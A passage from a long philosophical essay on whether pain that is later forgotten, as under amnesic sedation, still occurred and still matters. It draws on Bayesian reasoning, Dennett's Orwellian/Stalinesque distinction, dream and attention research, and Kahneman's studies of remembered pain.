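Suppose that pain and no pain seem equally likely before anyone asks her. Suppose also that people normally remember 80% of such pains, and that 5% of people who felt no pain falsely remember it. We can then work out what to expect from 200 patients like her, half of whom were in pain.

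| | Remember pain | Remember none |
|---|---|---|
| No drug, 100 in pain | 80 | 20 |
| No drug, 100 not in pain | 5 | 95 |
| Amnesic drug, 100 in pain | 5 | 95 |
| Amnesic drug, 100 not in pain | 5 | 95 |

Without a drug, 115 patients remember no pain, and 20 of them were in pain. So a missing memory lowers the probability that a patient was in pain from 0.5 to 20/115, or about 0.17. Now suppose a drug cuts the share of patients in pain who later remember it from 80% to 5%. Then 190 patients remember no pain, and 95 of them were in pain, so the probability is still 0.5. The missing memory is no longer evidence either way, because it is equally likely whether or not the patient was in pain.

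Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds of pain afterwards = odds of pain before × Pr(no memory | pain) / Pr(no memory | no pain)

Without the drug, the fraction is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. With the drug, it is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so a missing memory leaves the probability unchanged. Most real drugs are somewhere in between. If a patient would still remember 30% of such pains, a missing memory lowers the probability only to about 0.42. The doctor who told Marks that a pain he didn't remember hadn't happened was discussing sedation, which makes a missing memory much weaker evidence that there was no pain.

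The drug also makes a memory of pain useless as evidence of pain. An undrugged patient who remembers pain was probably in pain (80/85, or about 0.94), but only half of the drugged patients who seem to remember pain had any.

What the patient did at the time is still good evidence of whether she was in pain. If 70% of patients in pain tell the nurse that it hurts, and 10% of the others do, then her saying so raises the probability that she was in pain from 0.5 to 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. Her amnesia doesn't lower that probability, as long as the drug makes a missing memory equally likely whether or not she was in pain.

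The 80% figure is harder to justify than the arithmetic. To measure how often people forget pains, researchers need evidence other than memory that the forgotten pains occurred. In a hospital, they can ask patients about pain as it happens. But when an experience lasts a fraction of a second or happens during sleep, people can usually report it only after it has ended.

### A spot that changes colour

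In *Time and the Observer* (1992), the philosopher Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne argue that for very brief events, there may be no fact about whether an experience was forgotten or never happened. They begin with an easier case. Suppose someone tampers with your memory on Monday so that you recall a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, though no such woman was there. We would all agree that you didn't experience seeing her on Sunday. They call this kind of change Orwellian, after the ministry in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that rewrites old records. In a Stalinesque revision, named after Stalin's show trials, which were staged but accurately recorded, the brain alters the content before it becomes conscious, and memory then accurately preserves the altered experience.

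They apply this distinction to an illusion called colour phi. A red spot flashes on a screen, and 200 milliseconds later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People see one spot that moves and turns from red to green about halfway. In 1976 Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau had people use a pointer to mark where the colour seemed to change. The brain has no information about the green spot until it flashes, so it must construct the movement afterwards.

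On the Stalinesque account, the person doesn't consciously see the red spot until the brain has registered the green one and filled in the movement. On the Orwellian account, the person consciously sees a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one. A moment later the brain replaces the memory of both with a memory of one moving spot. If so, the person had two experiences that they will sincerely deny having had.

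Asking people to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot would not settle the question. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people would press just as quickly whether or not a green spot followed, and too quickly for the brain to have waited for the green spot. An Orwellian would conclude that people were conscious of the red spot before the green one appeared. But a Stalinesque theorist can reply that the brain detected the red spot unconsciously and started the press before the person was conscious of anything. Both theories can explain the press, the later report and how the illusion seems to the person, so the fraction in Bayes' theorem is 1 for every observation, as it was for the drugged patients.

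Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the two accounts differ only verbally, and call this "a difference that makes no difference." They base this on how the brain works as well as on the lack of evidence. The brain works out shape, colour and movement in different places and at different times, and they argue that there is no central place where a content has to arrive to become conscious. If there were, every revision would happen either before or after that point, even if nobody could tell which. On their alternative, the Multiple Drafts model, the brain keeps revising many partial accounts at once, and none is the official version. They compare this to an author who emails drafts to colleagues and keeps changing them. Most readers may have seen an early draft, so calling any one draft "published" is rather arbitrary.

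It seems well established that the brain has no central place where consciousness happens, but this doesn't quite prove their conclusion. Consciousness could depend on a process that spreads across the brain and still begins at a roughly definite time, as global workspace theorists believe. Some revisions would then be borderline cases, but others would clearly come before or after that time.

Even if Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, their argument applies only to intervals of a few hundred milliseconds. They accept that the distinction works over longer periods, as in the party example. The pull on the patient's shoulder lasted several seconds and the doctor asked about her memory the next day, so their argument gives no reason to doubt that there was a fact about whether it hurt.

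### Looking for the revision in the brain

Some researchers think brain recordings can separate the two stages. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, showed 18 people a vertical line and then pairs of lines further and further out, so that two streams seemed to spread from the centre. The sequence took 271 milliseconds. In some trials one line had a small break, with its lower half shifted to the left or right. People saw the break in every line of the stream, and about 70% of the time they correctly said which way it was shifted. If a later line had the opposite break, their answers fell to chance. Earlier experiments had shown that people can't report the two breaks separately.

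Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and a statistical program learned to distinguish one kind of trial from another. The program could detect a break about 200 milliseconds after it appeared, mainly from electrodes at the back of the head. It could also detect a second break, even though people didn't see that break as a separate event. A different pattern, further forward on the head, replaced the first about 360 milliseconds after the stream began. This later pattern differed between correct and incorrect answers but didn't help to distinguish streams with one break from streams with two.

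Menétrey and colleagues conclude that the brain first registers each break unconsciously and then forms a single conscious percept, which is a Stalinesque account. An Orwellian can say instead that the early activity was a brief experience of each break, and that the later activity replaced the memory of it. The experimenters call the early stage unconscious because people can't report the separate breaks, but the two sides disagree about whether people can be conscious of something they can't report. The experimenters acknowledge that the recordings don't show exactly when conscious perception occurs. The later activity might even reflect deciding on an answer, since a similar signal is often missing when people see something but don't have to report it.

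Making people report sooner also gives an ambiguous result. In an illusion called metacontrast, people fail to see a briefly flashed shape if a second shape appears around it a moment later. Joel Lachter and Frank Durgin found in 1999 that when people had to answer quickly, they were much better at telling whether the first shape had been there. The information was apparently available for a moment and then lost, as an Orwellian would expect. But the quick answers might have come from unconscious processing.

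We could choose between the accounts of colour phi if we knew how long a flash takes to become conscious. Call this time *L*, and suppose the brain needs about 150 milliseconds to identify a colour. The green spot appears at 200 milliseconds, so the brain can't begin to fill in the movement until about 350. The Stalinesque account therefore requires that

*L* ≥ 200 + 150 = 350 milliseconds

and the Orwellian account requires *L* to be less than that. Fleming and Michel have argued from illusions of this kind that conscious vision does take about 350 milliseconds or more. Arstila and Railo, in *Too slow to see?*, reply that it can emerge at around 200 milliseconds and that Fleming and Michel rely on rare effects. Aranyosi, in *Is consciousness slow?*, suggests treating the influence of later stimuli as a confounding factor when looking for the brain activity behind conscious vision. If 200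 milliseconds is right for the red spot, people see it standing still and then forget that they did.

However, *L* may not have a single value. A person might see that something has flashed before seeing its colour, and see the colour before seeing whether it moved. The first experience of the red spot could then be real but incomplete, with the movement added later. This would combine parts of both accounts, and it fits the fact that the brain identifies different features at different speeds.

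### Are dreams experiences?

Someone who wakes and describes a long dream could be remembering an experience or could have acquired the memory on waking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) traces the modern debate to the philosopher Norman Malcolm, who argued in the 1950s that it makes no sense to call dreams experiences during sleep. Malcolm held that a person who is sound asleep can't be conscious in any way. He argued that all we have are the stories people tell when they wake, and that we learn what "dream" means from them. He would say that a sleeper who talks or thrashes about isn't fully asleep.

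Malcolm's critics replied that we don't need a single decisive test to believe in something. We can believe that people have experiences during sleep if this fits best with everything else we know. Malcolm also denied that brain recordings could count as evidence about dreams, which now looks like a decision about how to use the word "dream".

Dennett meant his 1976 objection to be testable. On the usual view, the brain composes a dream, presents it to consciousness during sleep, and stores it. Dennett suggested that the brain might instead compose the dream unconsciously and load it into memory, like a cassette, for the person to "remember" on waking. The person would then consciously recall a dream they had never consciously experienced. Dennett claimed only that neither dream reports nor armchair reasoning could rule this out, not that it was true.

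The idea explains a puzzling kind of dream, in which the story seems to build towards an event that hasn't happened yet. In the nineteenth century Alfred Maury dreamt at length about the French Revolution, ending with his own execution by guillotine, and woke to find that the headboard had fallen on his neck. Rosen (2013), in *What I make up when I wake up*, calls these suspense dreams and describes one from an experiment. A researcher dripped water on a sleeper's back, and the sleeper reported that he had been singing in an opera when water struck the soprano, and that he felt it on his own back when he bent down to help her. If the brain puts the story together on waking, it can make up earlier events that lead to the falling headboard or the dripping water.

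### Answers from inside a dream

The best evidence against the cassette theory comes from lucid dreams, in which people know they are dreaming. Most muscles are paralysed during REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, but the eyes can still move. Before going to sleep, lucid dreamers agree on an eye signal, such as left-right-left-right. They make the signal when they realise they are dreaming, while recordings show REM sleep. After waking, they describe having made it. They can also signal at the beginning and end of an activity in the dream, so that researchers can time it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early results suggest that counting takes about as long in a lucid dream as it does awake, and that walking takes longer. If dreams were ready-made memories, they wouldn't have to take any particular amount of time.

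Karen Konkoly, Ken Paller and colleagues (2021), including teams in three other countries, asked 36 people questions while they slept. One dreamer heard "eight minus six" and answered by moving his eyes left and right twice. Of 158 questions put to people who had signalled that they were lucid, 29 got a correct answer, 5 got a wrong one, and the rest got an unclear answer or none. The success rate was low, but the dreamers gave the correct answers several minutes before waking, so memories that appeared only on waking can't explain them.

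To answer, the dreamer has to understand the question, remember the agreed code, and use it. A defender of the cassette theory could say that the unconscious process that composes the dream also did the subtraction. Sceptics make the same reply about anaesthetised patients who squeeze a hand on command, and it is no more attractive here. Rosen considers whether the eye signals could just be a well-practised reflex, and answers that a reflex should also appear in sleep without lucid dreams, whereas the signals occur alongside reports of lucidity.

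This shows that people can have experiences while asleep, but lucid dreams are unusual, so it doesn't follow that every remembered dream was an experience. Patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who aren't paralysed during REM sleep, provide some evidence about ordinary dreams. They run or fight while asleep, and often describe a matching dream when they wake. But Rosen notes that eye movements in non-lucid dreams are hard to match with what people later report, and that sleep-talking often matches dream reports only loosely.

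Rosen thinks people do have experiences during sleep but often report them inaccurately, because dreams are strange, memory of them fades fast, and people fill the gaps with a sensible story after waking. A sleeper might feel water, wake, and then add a soprano and a reason for bending down. This would explain suspense dreams without treating all dreams as cassettes. On this view, a dream report can be good evidence that the sleeper had an experience but a poor guide to its content.

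### Nights with no dream to report

When researchers wake people from REM sleep, people report a dream about 82% of the time, compared with 43% for other sleep. Either dreams are less common outside REM sleep or people forget more of them. If *d* is the share of awakenings that interrupt a dream and *m* is the share of those dreams that people remember, then, leaving aside false reports,

share of awakenings with a report = *d* × *m*

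For sleep outside REM, *d* × *m* = 0.43. People might dream 43% of the time and remember every dream, or dream all the time and remember 43% of their dreams. We can't tell which from this one equation, because it has two unknowns. The 80% in the example of the 200 patients had the same problem.

Waking people repeatedly during the night helps a little, because it gives them less time to forget. Francesca Siclari, Giulio Tononi and colleagues (2017) did this and asked people what had last been going through their minds. In both REM and non-REM sleep, people were more likely to report a dream if a region towards the back of the cortex had been producing fewer of the slow waves typical of deep sleep. In a further test with seven people, the researchers monitored this region during non-REM sleep and correctly predicted whether the sleeper would report a dream about 87% of the time.

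The region could be where the brain unconsciously composes memories of dreams that were never experienced. But when people reported a face in a dream, an area that responds to faces in waking life had been more active, and the simplest explanation is that they had been having an experience much like seeing a face.

Some people say on waking that they had been dreaming, but can't recall anything about the dream. Researchers call these white dreams. People who report them seem to have forgotten everything about an experience except that they had it. Siclari and colleagues found that brain activity before white dreams also differed from activity before awakenings when people reported no dream, again towards the back of the cortex. This suggests that people who report white dreams are often right that they had been dreaming.

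In a white dream, a person wakes feeling that they dreamt but can't recall what the dream was about. They may have forgotten a vivid dream, but Peter Fazekas, Georgina Nemeth and Morten Overgaard (2019) argue that the dream may have been faint or indistinct to begin with, so that there was little to recall. The feeling of having dreamt could also be mistaken. Researchers could expose sleepers to a quiet sound or a smell and, after a white dream, ask them to choose which of two things it might have been about. If they chose correctly more often than chance, some content must have survived. If they didn't, the content could have disappeared or never been there.

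### Twelve letters and a tone

George Sperling's experiment with twelve flashed letters raises the same question about waking vision. When asked for all the letters, people could report only four or five. But when a tone right after the flash indicated which of the three rows to report, they could usually name about three of its four letters. They didn't know in advance which row it would be, so they must have had information about roughly nine of the twelve letters. When the tone came a second later, most of this advantage was gone.

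Block thinks that experience overflows working memory. On his view, people consciously see all or nearly all the letters, but can get only a few into working memory, which they report from, before the rest fade. Cheng, in *Iconic memory and attention in the overflow debate*, calls the postdiction interpretation the most prominent alternative. On this interpretation, the brain holds the letters unconsciously until the tone determines which row becomes conscious. Block's view implies that people forget roughly eight letters they consciously saw, while the postdiction interpretation implies that they never consciously saw those letters.

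Experiments show that a late cue can change what people say they saw. Claire Sergent and colleagues (2013) briefly showed faint stripes on one side of a screen and then drew people's attention to that side. The cue made people more likely to report seeing the stripes, even when it came 400 milliseconds after the stripes. The postdiction interpretation would lead us to expect this result, but the cue might instead have saved a fading memory of stripes that people had dimly seen.

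Zohar Bronfman and colleagues (2014) looked for overflow more directly. They flashed rows of coloured letters and had people remember one row. People could also judge whether the colours in the other rows varied a lot or a little, without getting worse at remembering the letters. Bronfman and colleagues concluded that people had experienced the colours in the other rows. Emily Ward, Adam Bear and Brian Scholl (2016) repeated the task but changed the colour of every unattended letter partway through a trial. People still judged the variety well and didn't notice that any colour had changed, so they may have been aware only of how varied the colours were, without seeing each one. This result weakens the original inference, because an impression of variety is a single fact that can easily fit into working memory. But it doesn't prove that people failed to see the individual colours, since they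 would have had to remember the old colours to notice the change.

### Missing a gorilla

In one experiment, people counted basketball passes while a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game, and about half of them later said they hadn't noticed her. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Jeremy Wolfe suggested in 1999 that it might instead be inattentional amnesia, meaning that people see the gorilla but don't remember it because they weren't attending to it.

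The experiments on attribute amnesia suggest that people can forget information immediately after using it. In another such experiment, described in Serious Science, people could almost always locate a letter among three digits, but were close to chance when unexpectedly asked to identify it. But they had attended to the letter, at least for a moment, whereas people counting passes don't need to attend to the gorilla.

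We can test whether people forget something within a moment of seeing it by having them respond while it is still there. But telling people to watch for something odd makes them attend to it, so experimenters led them to expect the wrong thing. While people counted moving shapes, an extra shape, such as a blue cross, crossed the screen. The experimenters told those who missed it to press a key as soon as they saw anything unexpected. The cross appeared twice more, and then a red letter E crossed in the opposite direction, staying in view for five seconds. Of 100 people who had missed the first object, 13 also missed the new one. Of another 100, for whom the final object was the same as before, only four missed it.

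Amnesia doesn't easily explain those 13 cases, because people would have had to keep forgetting an object that was still in front of them. They might have seen a moving shape without realising that it was unusual, but that would be a failure of recognition rather than memory.

*Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness* (Rensink, 2025), a conference presentation, measured how objects affected people who reported not seeing them, rather than relying only on their reports. Observers tracked several moving items, and in half of 300 trials a cue such as an arrow briefly appeared. If people had experienced the unreported cues normally and then forgotten them, those cues should have had the same effect as the reported ones. They had a different effect, and Rensink concludes that inattentional blindness is mostly a failure of perception. This is reasonable, but the brain may also have processed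 the unreported cues more weakly from the start, and a weak experience that people soon forget could have a different effect from a strong one that they remember.

### Seeing more than people admit

Both sides of the debate about blindness and amnesia usually believe people who say they noticed nothing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* tests whether such reports are accurate, with more than 25,000 people. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared at one side for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people analysed, 107 said they noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. About 64% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

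Suppose that a share *k* of these 107 people had the information and the others guessed. Then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.636

which gives *k* ≈ 0.27. So perhaps a quarter of the people whom a standard experiment would have counted as blind to the line could say where it was. The experimenters prefer to think of awareness as a matter of degree, with many people having a little information instead of a few having all of it. Even people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

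People may deny noticing something because they are cautious. To measure this, the experimenters asked the same question of people who had seen no extra object. In their last experiment, which used a moving shape, 71% of those shown the shape said they had noticed something, and so did 7% of those not shown it. The other 29% of those shown the shape said they had noticed nothing. If people were equally prone to both mistakes, about 29% of those not shown the shape would have said they noticed something. The much lower figure of 7% shows that people said yes only when they were fairly sure.

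These results count against the idea that inattention always prevents perception, and against amnesia as a complete explanation, because some of the information was still available when the experimenters asked. The experimenters tentatively think that the people who answered correctly had been conscious of the object, because a deliberate judgement about what something looked like normally indicates conscious vision. The results don't show this, though, and someone who accepts unconscious perception could disagree.

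The same caution might affect patients. A patient with a vague impression of something unpleasant may say no to the yes-or-no question "Do you remember any pain?" A hospital could instead ask whether the doctor had pulled once or twice and tell patients to guess if they weren't sure. If patients as a group guessed better than chance, and nobody had told them the answer, some of them must have kept a record of the procedure, though perhaps only of the pull and not of any pain.

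### What a live measurement has to assume

A key press, an eye signal or a squeeze of the hand can show that a brain process used some information at a particular time, and therefore that the information wasn't added later. In the three-switch model, this means the switch for immediate use was on. To conclude that the person was having an experience, we also have to assume that using information in that way requires one. That assumption seems safer for a dreamer who solves a subtraction problem than for someone who presses a button 250 milliseconds after a flash.

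A brain recording could in principle detect an experience that the person never acts on, but researchers first have to find out which activity to look for. Suppose they test undrugged volunteers and find a signal that appears in 90% of those who say they are in pain and 10% of those who say they aren't. If the signal then appears in a sedated patient who had a 0.5 probability of being in pain, that probability rises to 0.9, and her later amnesia wouldn't change it.

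But all the volunteers behind the 90% figure could report their pain and would probably remember it. The signal might come from the pain, from preparing to report it, or from storing a memory of it. If it comes from storing the memory, an amnesic drug could remove the signal without removing the pain, and the doctor could learn no more from the missing signal than from the patient's missing memory.

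Researchers could test whether the signal depends on lasting storage by studying lightly sedated volunteers. In the word experiment by Veselis and colleagues, people on a low dose of propofol responded normally at the time but forgot much more than usual by the end of the day. If similar volunteers said that a stimulus hurt, showed the signal and later forgot the pain, then the signal probably doesn't depend on lasting storage. To rule out that it comes from preparing an answer, researchers could leave out the question on some trials and see whether the signal still appeared.

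That would make the signal much better evidence about the patient with the dislocated shoulder, but it would still depend on what the volunteers said. If Block is right that people experience more than they can report, a signal chosen because it matches reports could miss experiences that people can't report.

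## Whether pain that will be forgotten matters

If a doctor knew that the sedated patient was in pain during the pull, and that the pain would have no later effects, she might still have had a reason to want more pain relief, because an experience that changes nothing later may be bad while it lasts.

We can divide the badness of a painful procedure into two parts:

*B* = *D* + *L*

We can judge a pain by how bad it is while it lasts and by how bad its later effects are, such as nightmares or a dread of hospitals. Almost everyone agrees that the later effects count, but some deny that the pain itself does. They hold that harm lies in what stays with the person, so a drug that removes every later effect removes the harm.

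Marks's doctor spoke as if he held this view when he told Marks that a pain he didn't remember hadn't happened. *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* (Salis and Brenna, 2022) presents a more careful version, defining harm as a *lasting* drop in someone's wellbeing below a reasonably acceptable level. The paper doesn't conclude that doctors may ignore forgotten pain, but its definition makes it hard to call such pain a harm.

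The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained why it is tempting to think that forgotten pain does not matter. In a talk, Kahneman (2015) distinguished an experiencing self, which can answer "Does it hurt now?", from a remembering self, which "keeps score" and tells the story of a person's life. "I am my remembering self," he wrote in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2011), adding that the self who does his living is like a stranger to him. His experiments show how much people's choices depend on what they remember.

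### Choosing the longer pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students do two trials with a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which most students found less painful but still painful. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one. The experimenters then told each student there would be a third trial and let him choose which of the first two to repeat.

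Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long trial, although the short one would have caused them less pain. The students had reported their discomfort throughout both trials on a scale from 0 to 14. It was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both, then fell by about 2.7 during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. If it fell steadily, those 30 seconds added discomfort averaging about 7. But if we score each trial by the average of its worst and final moments, treating the 60-second reading as the worst, the short trial scores 8.4 and the long one about 7.0. Kahneman and colleagues had already found that this average predicts people's later judgements fairly well and that duration adds little to the prediction, a pattern known as duration neglect.

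Of the 32 students, 17 knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but this knowledge had little to do with their choices. One of them muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students had the information and didn't use it. That fits those 17, but the other 15 may have lost the information or never stored it. Duration neglect is therefore evidence of which parts of a record people consult when they choose, but much weaker evidence of which parts of the experience their brains recorded. It doesn't establish that the brain stores the worst and last moments and discards the rest.

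Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the long trial a mistake because adding moments of misery should make an experience worse, a rule that Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) say has the force of logic. Someone who thinks only the memory matters would reject this rule, since the long trial left a better memory. But the students didn't seem to be accepting extra pain to get a better memory. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any of them would have kept his hand in the water if offered a towel after 60 seconds.

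### A gentler end to a colonoscopy

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea on 682 outpatients having their bowel examined with a flexible tube. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute, and rated the whole procedure once the drugs had worn off.

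| | Usual ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Discomfort as remembered, out of 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The difference in remembered discomfort is small but unlikely to be due to chance, whereas the unadjusted difference in how many patients returned could easily be. After Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' histories, the reasons for the examination and its findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the extended ending, but the plausible range was 2% to 96%.

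Average pain multiplied by the length of the procedure was about 99 for the usual ending and 97 for the extended one. The patients with the extended ending remembered the procedure more favorably but had suffered about as much as the others, so this trial doesn't show people preferring more pain. Remembered discomfort also seems to have depended on more than the worst and final moments, because it correlated more closely with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). It hardly correlated with duration (0.10). Midazolam, which nearly 90% of the patients had received, doesn't seem to explain this, because the correlation with duration was no higher among those who had no drugs (0.01).

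If memory guides choice, a person's willingness to repeat a procedure is poor evidence of how bad it was. The patient with the dislocated shoulder would probably agree to the same sedative next time, because she has no bad memory of the procedure. She would agree as readily after an agonising pull as after a painless one.

Kahneman and colleagues saw a problem for consent. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for the sake of a better memory, yet people who have experienced both versions tend to prefer the longer one, which includes the extra pain. This later preference is based on experience, which we usually trust more than a description, but also on a faulty evaluation of that experience. They left open which preference a doctor should follow.

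### Surgery with a paralysing drug

In the 1940s, some doctors operated on patients given only curare, which paralyses the muscles but doesn't dull pain. The patients later complained that they had felt every cut. Their doctors didn't believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children, until one doctor took curare himself and confirmed that it doesn't stop pain. Dennett tells this story in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978, reprinted in *Brainstorms*, 1981). He also imagines a drug that leaves patients in pain but paralysed and amnesic, in effect curare with an amnesic added.

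Most people think this mixture would be an unacceptable substitute for an anaesthetic, even if it were cheaper and safer. Dennett had met some people who said they would happily accept it, and he thought they had been misled by a philosophical theory that ties pain too closely to behaviour. The comparison is a clean test of *D*. If the mixture works perfectly, neither it nor the anaesthetic leaves any later distress, so anyone who would pay extra for the anaesthetic must care about the pain itself.

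The preference seems to survive even if we stipulate that the surgery leaves no other effects, such as raised blood pressure, and that people trust the amnesic to work. The case has a more serious limit, which is that the paralysed patient uses her pain throughout. She recognises it, dreads the next cut and wants to scream. The case therefore supports the view that pain can be bad without lasting effects, but it isn't evidence either way about pain that no other process uses.

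Dennett was partly asking how we know that ordinary anaesthetics aren't mixtures of this kind. One anaesthetist told him that when a patient might have been awake, the team sometimes gave the amnesic scopolamine "to get us off the hook." Dennett answered that anaesthetics suppress the system that arouses the cortex, and so stop the brain from completing the analysis that pain normally requires. Unlike patients' silence and amnesia, this is a reason to think that they feel nothing.

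### A patient who doesn't know whether it is over

In *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*, Savulescu retells a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You need an excruciating operation for which there is no anaesthetic, and afterwards the doctors will give you a drug that makes you forget it. You wake up in hospital, and the staff say one patient had the operation yesterday and another will have it today, but they aren't sure which you are. Parfit claims you have reason to hope you had it yesterday. In the version in *Parfit on Pains, Pleasures, and the Time of their Occurrence*, yesterday's operation took ten hours, the longest ever, and many people would still prefer to have had it than to face a much shorter one later today.

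Your relief at learning that you had just been through ten hours of pain doesn't show that forgotten pain is nothing. Today's operation comes with the same drug, so if amnesia made pain harmless, you would have no reason to mind having it today. Amnesia can't explain the relief either, because people who remember a painful operation are also glad that it is over. Parfit used the case to illustrate our "bias towards the future" (Parfit 1995), the tendency to care more about good and bad experiences when they are still to come.

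The case doesn't show whether yesterday's pain was bad. A week earlier you would have chosen the shorter operation, and it's hard to see how ten hours of agony could become less bad just because the date changed. Savulescu asks the practical question of whether hospitals owe compensation to patients who wake up in pain during surgery, and how bad such pain is for someone who can't remember it.

### Torture for money, and pain before death

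Like Rapaport, the philosopher Amy Kind answered the reader's question about a colonoscopy. She imagined an offer of $10,000 for an hour of agony, after which the torturer gives you a drug that makes you forget it completely. Kind thinks that if we aren't inclined to accept, we must believe that unremembered pain is still pain. She then asks whether it matters if the reward is a million dollars, or if the torture lasts six hours or three weeks.

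A refusal might reflect doubts about the drug or fear of injury. Accepting also proves little, because people take unpleasant jobs that they remember. Comparing the prices people ask for different lengths of torture would be more informative. Someone who cared only about lasting effects should ask no more for three weeks of agony than for three weeks of dreamless sleep, since both take the same amount of time, but hardly anybody would set those prices equal.

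Kind also suspects that most colonoscopy patients feel only discomfort, because they usually get a painkiller as well as a sedative. But in the trial by Redelmeier and colleagues, patients' worst pain averaged about 8 out of 10, even though more than 80% of them had received meperidine, the painkiller Kind mentions under the name Demerol.

Death raises the same question without an imaginary drug. Suppose two people will both die at noon. One spends the last hour unconscious, and the other spends it in agony with nobody watching. After noon, neither remembers anything, and neither will have nightmares or avoid hospitals. If an experience could harm someone only by having lasting effects on them, the agony would have done no harm.

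If a defender says that an hour is long enough to count as lasting, they concede that a pain can be a harm without any effects after it ends, and the dispute is only about how long the pain must last. Nightmares also pose a problem for the view that pain is bad only because of what follows, since they are bad partly because they are frightening at the time. If a nightmare can be bad in itself, we need some reason why the pull on the patient's shoulder can't be, other than that the pull came earlier.

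### Is amnesia a reason not to be afraid?

Carbonell (2014), in *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear*, argues that knowing she won't remember a painful procedure gives a patient no reason to fear it less, though a nurse might calm her by telling her so. Carbonell attributes the impression that it does give her a reason to three mistakes about personal identity, what we are anticipating, and how we use past evidence.

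The mistake about identity starts from the principle, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, that I am justified in special concern for a future person only if that person will be me. The patient might feel that the woman groaning under the sedative isn't quite her, since no memory will connect that woman to the one who goes home. Parfit described a similar case in a passage collected under the heading *amnesia*. He had taken sleeping pills that erased his memory of his last half hour awake, and wrote that during such a half hour he was on a "psychological branch-line" that would end when he fell asleep. But he added that he was still continuous with his past self. Likewise, the woman on the table will remember arriving at the hospital and being afraid. The memory loss comes after the pain, so it gives the patient no reason, beforehand, to regard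 the pain as someone else's.

People tend to picture a procedure by imagining how they will feel when it's over, so they can easily anticipate the wrong thing. The patient makes this mistake if she imagines waking up comfortable. She has reason to fear the pull, and the drug may not change how that feels.

Having no bad memories of five earlier procedures under sedation is not good evidence that a sixth won't hurt. With a strong amnesic, five missing memories are no better evidence than one, because the drug would block the memories whether or not the procedures hurt.

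Carbonell concludes only that if an amnesic reduces *L*, the patient has less reason to fear the procedure as a whole, because she is less likely to have nightmares afterwards. She has just as much reason to fear the pain itself. A nurse can honestly tell her that forgetting may make the following week easier, but not the next few minutes.

### Painkillers and amnesics in practice

Salis and Brenna divide pain into two kinds that roughly match *D* and *L*. Phenomenal pain is the immediate, localisable sensation (a narrower meaning than Block's). Abstract pain is everything else, including the memory and any later changes in mood or behaviour. Painkillers treat phenomenal pain, and amnesics are meant to prevent abstract pain.

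Salis and Brenna know of no setting in which doctors use an amnesic without any pain relief. One reason is that an injury raises blood pressure, stress hormones and blood sugar, and can lead to slow healing, infection or chronic pain, whether or not the patient remembers the pain. Current amnesics are also imperfect and may leave implicit memories. But opioid painkillers can cause nausea, slow a patient's breathing and lead to dependence. They therefore suggest a justification for conscious sedation during short procedures. The doctor gives enough painkiller to keep the pain just below the level that would cause physical harm, and adds an amnesic so that the patient forms no memory of the remaining pain.

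Salis and Brenna also mention that a doctor could in theory treat the body's reactions one by one, with beta-blockers for blood pressure and insulin for blood sugar. If every reaction were under control and the amnesic worked, a patient could be in agony without suffering any lasting loss, so by their definition she would not have been harmed. They still say that professionals must relieve severe pain when they can, and that relief beyond what the body needs is "a purely ethical imperative." But there would be no such imperative if the pain didn't matter in itself.

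Salis and Brenna include the word "lasting" because doctors promise to do no harm, and if every pain were a harm, doctors could never give an injection. But Salis and Brenna also say that doctors have to balance this duty against others. So we can call the sting of a needle a very small harm that the benefit outweighs, which explains why injections are acceptable without implying that forgotten agony is harmless.

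Salis and Brenna credit the anaesthetist Andrew Davidson with observing that infants and people with dementia are already almost like patients given a perfect amnesic drug, and they add H.M. as another example. If forgetting made pain unimportant, it would have been acceptable for a dentist to drill H.M.'s teeth without anaesthetic, as long as it did him no physical harm.

For the patient with the dislocated shoulder, the practical question is whether her sedative also dulled the pain. Salis and Brenna credit midazolam with some pain-relieving effect. However, *Midazolam and Ketamine Produce Distinct Neural Changes in Memory, Pain, and Fear*, a randomised trial, found that painful stimulation under light midazolam can come with increased coordination between brain areas, even though people are less likely to recall the details. This doesn't prove that the stimulation hurt as much as usual,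 but it is a reason not to assume that a drug that prevents the memory also prevents the pain. A few seconds of pain may still be better for her than the risks of a larger opioid dose, but the pain should be counted in that comparison.

### Pain that nobody minds

None of these cases belongs in the bottom row of the table of switches, where the brain doesn't store the pain and no other process interprets it. Someone in agony before death and Dennett's paralysed patient both want their pain to stop. Before judging whether a pain in that row matters, we have to ask whether it would be pain at all if nobody wanted it to stop.

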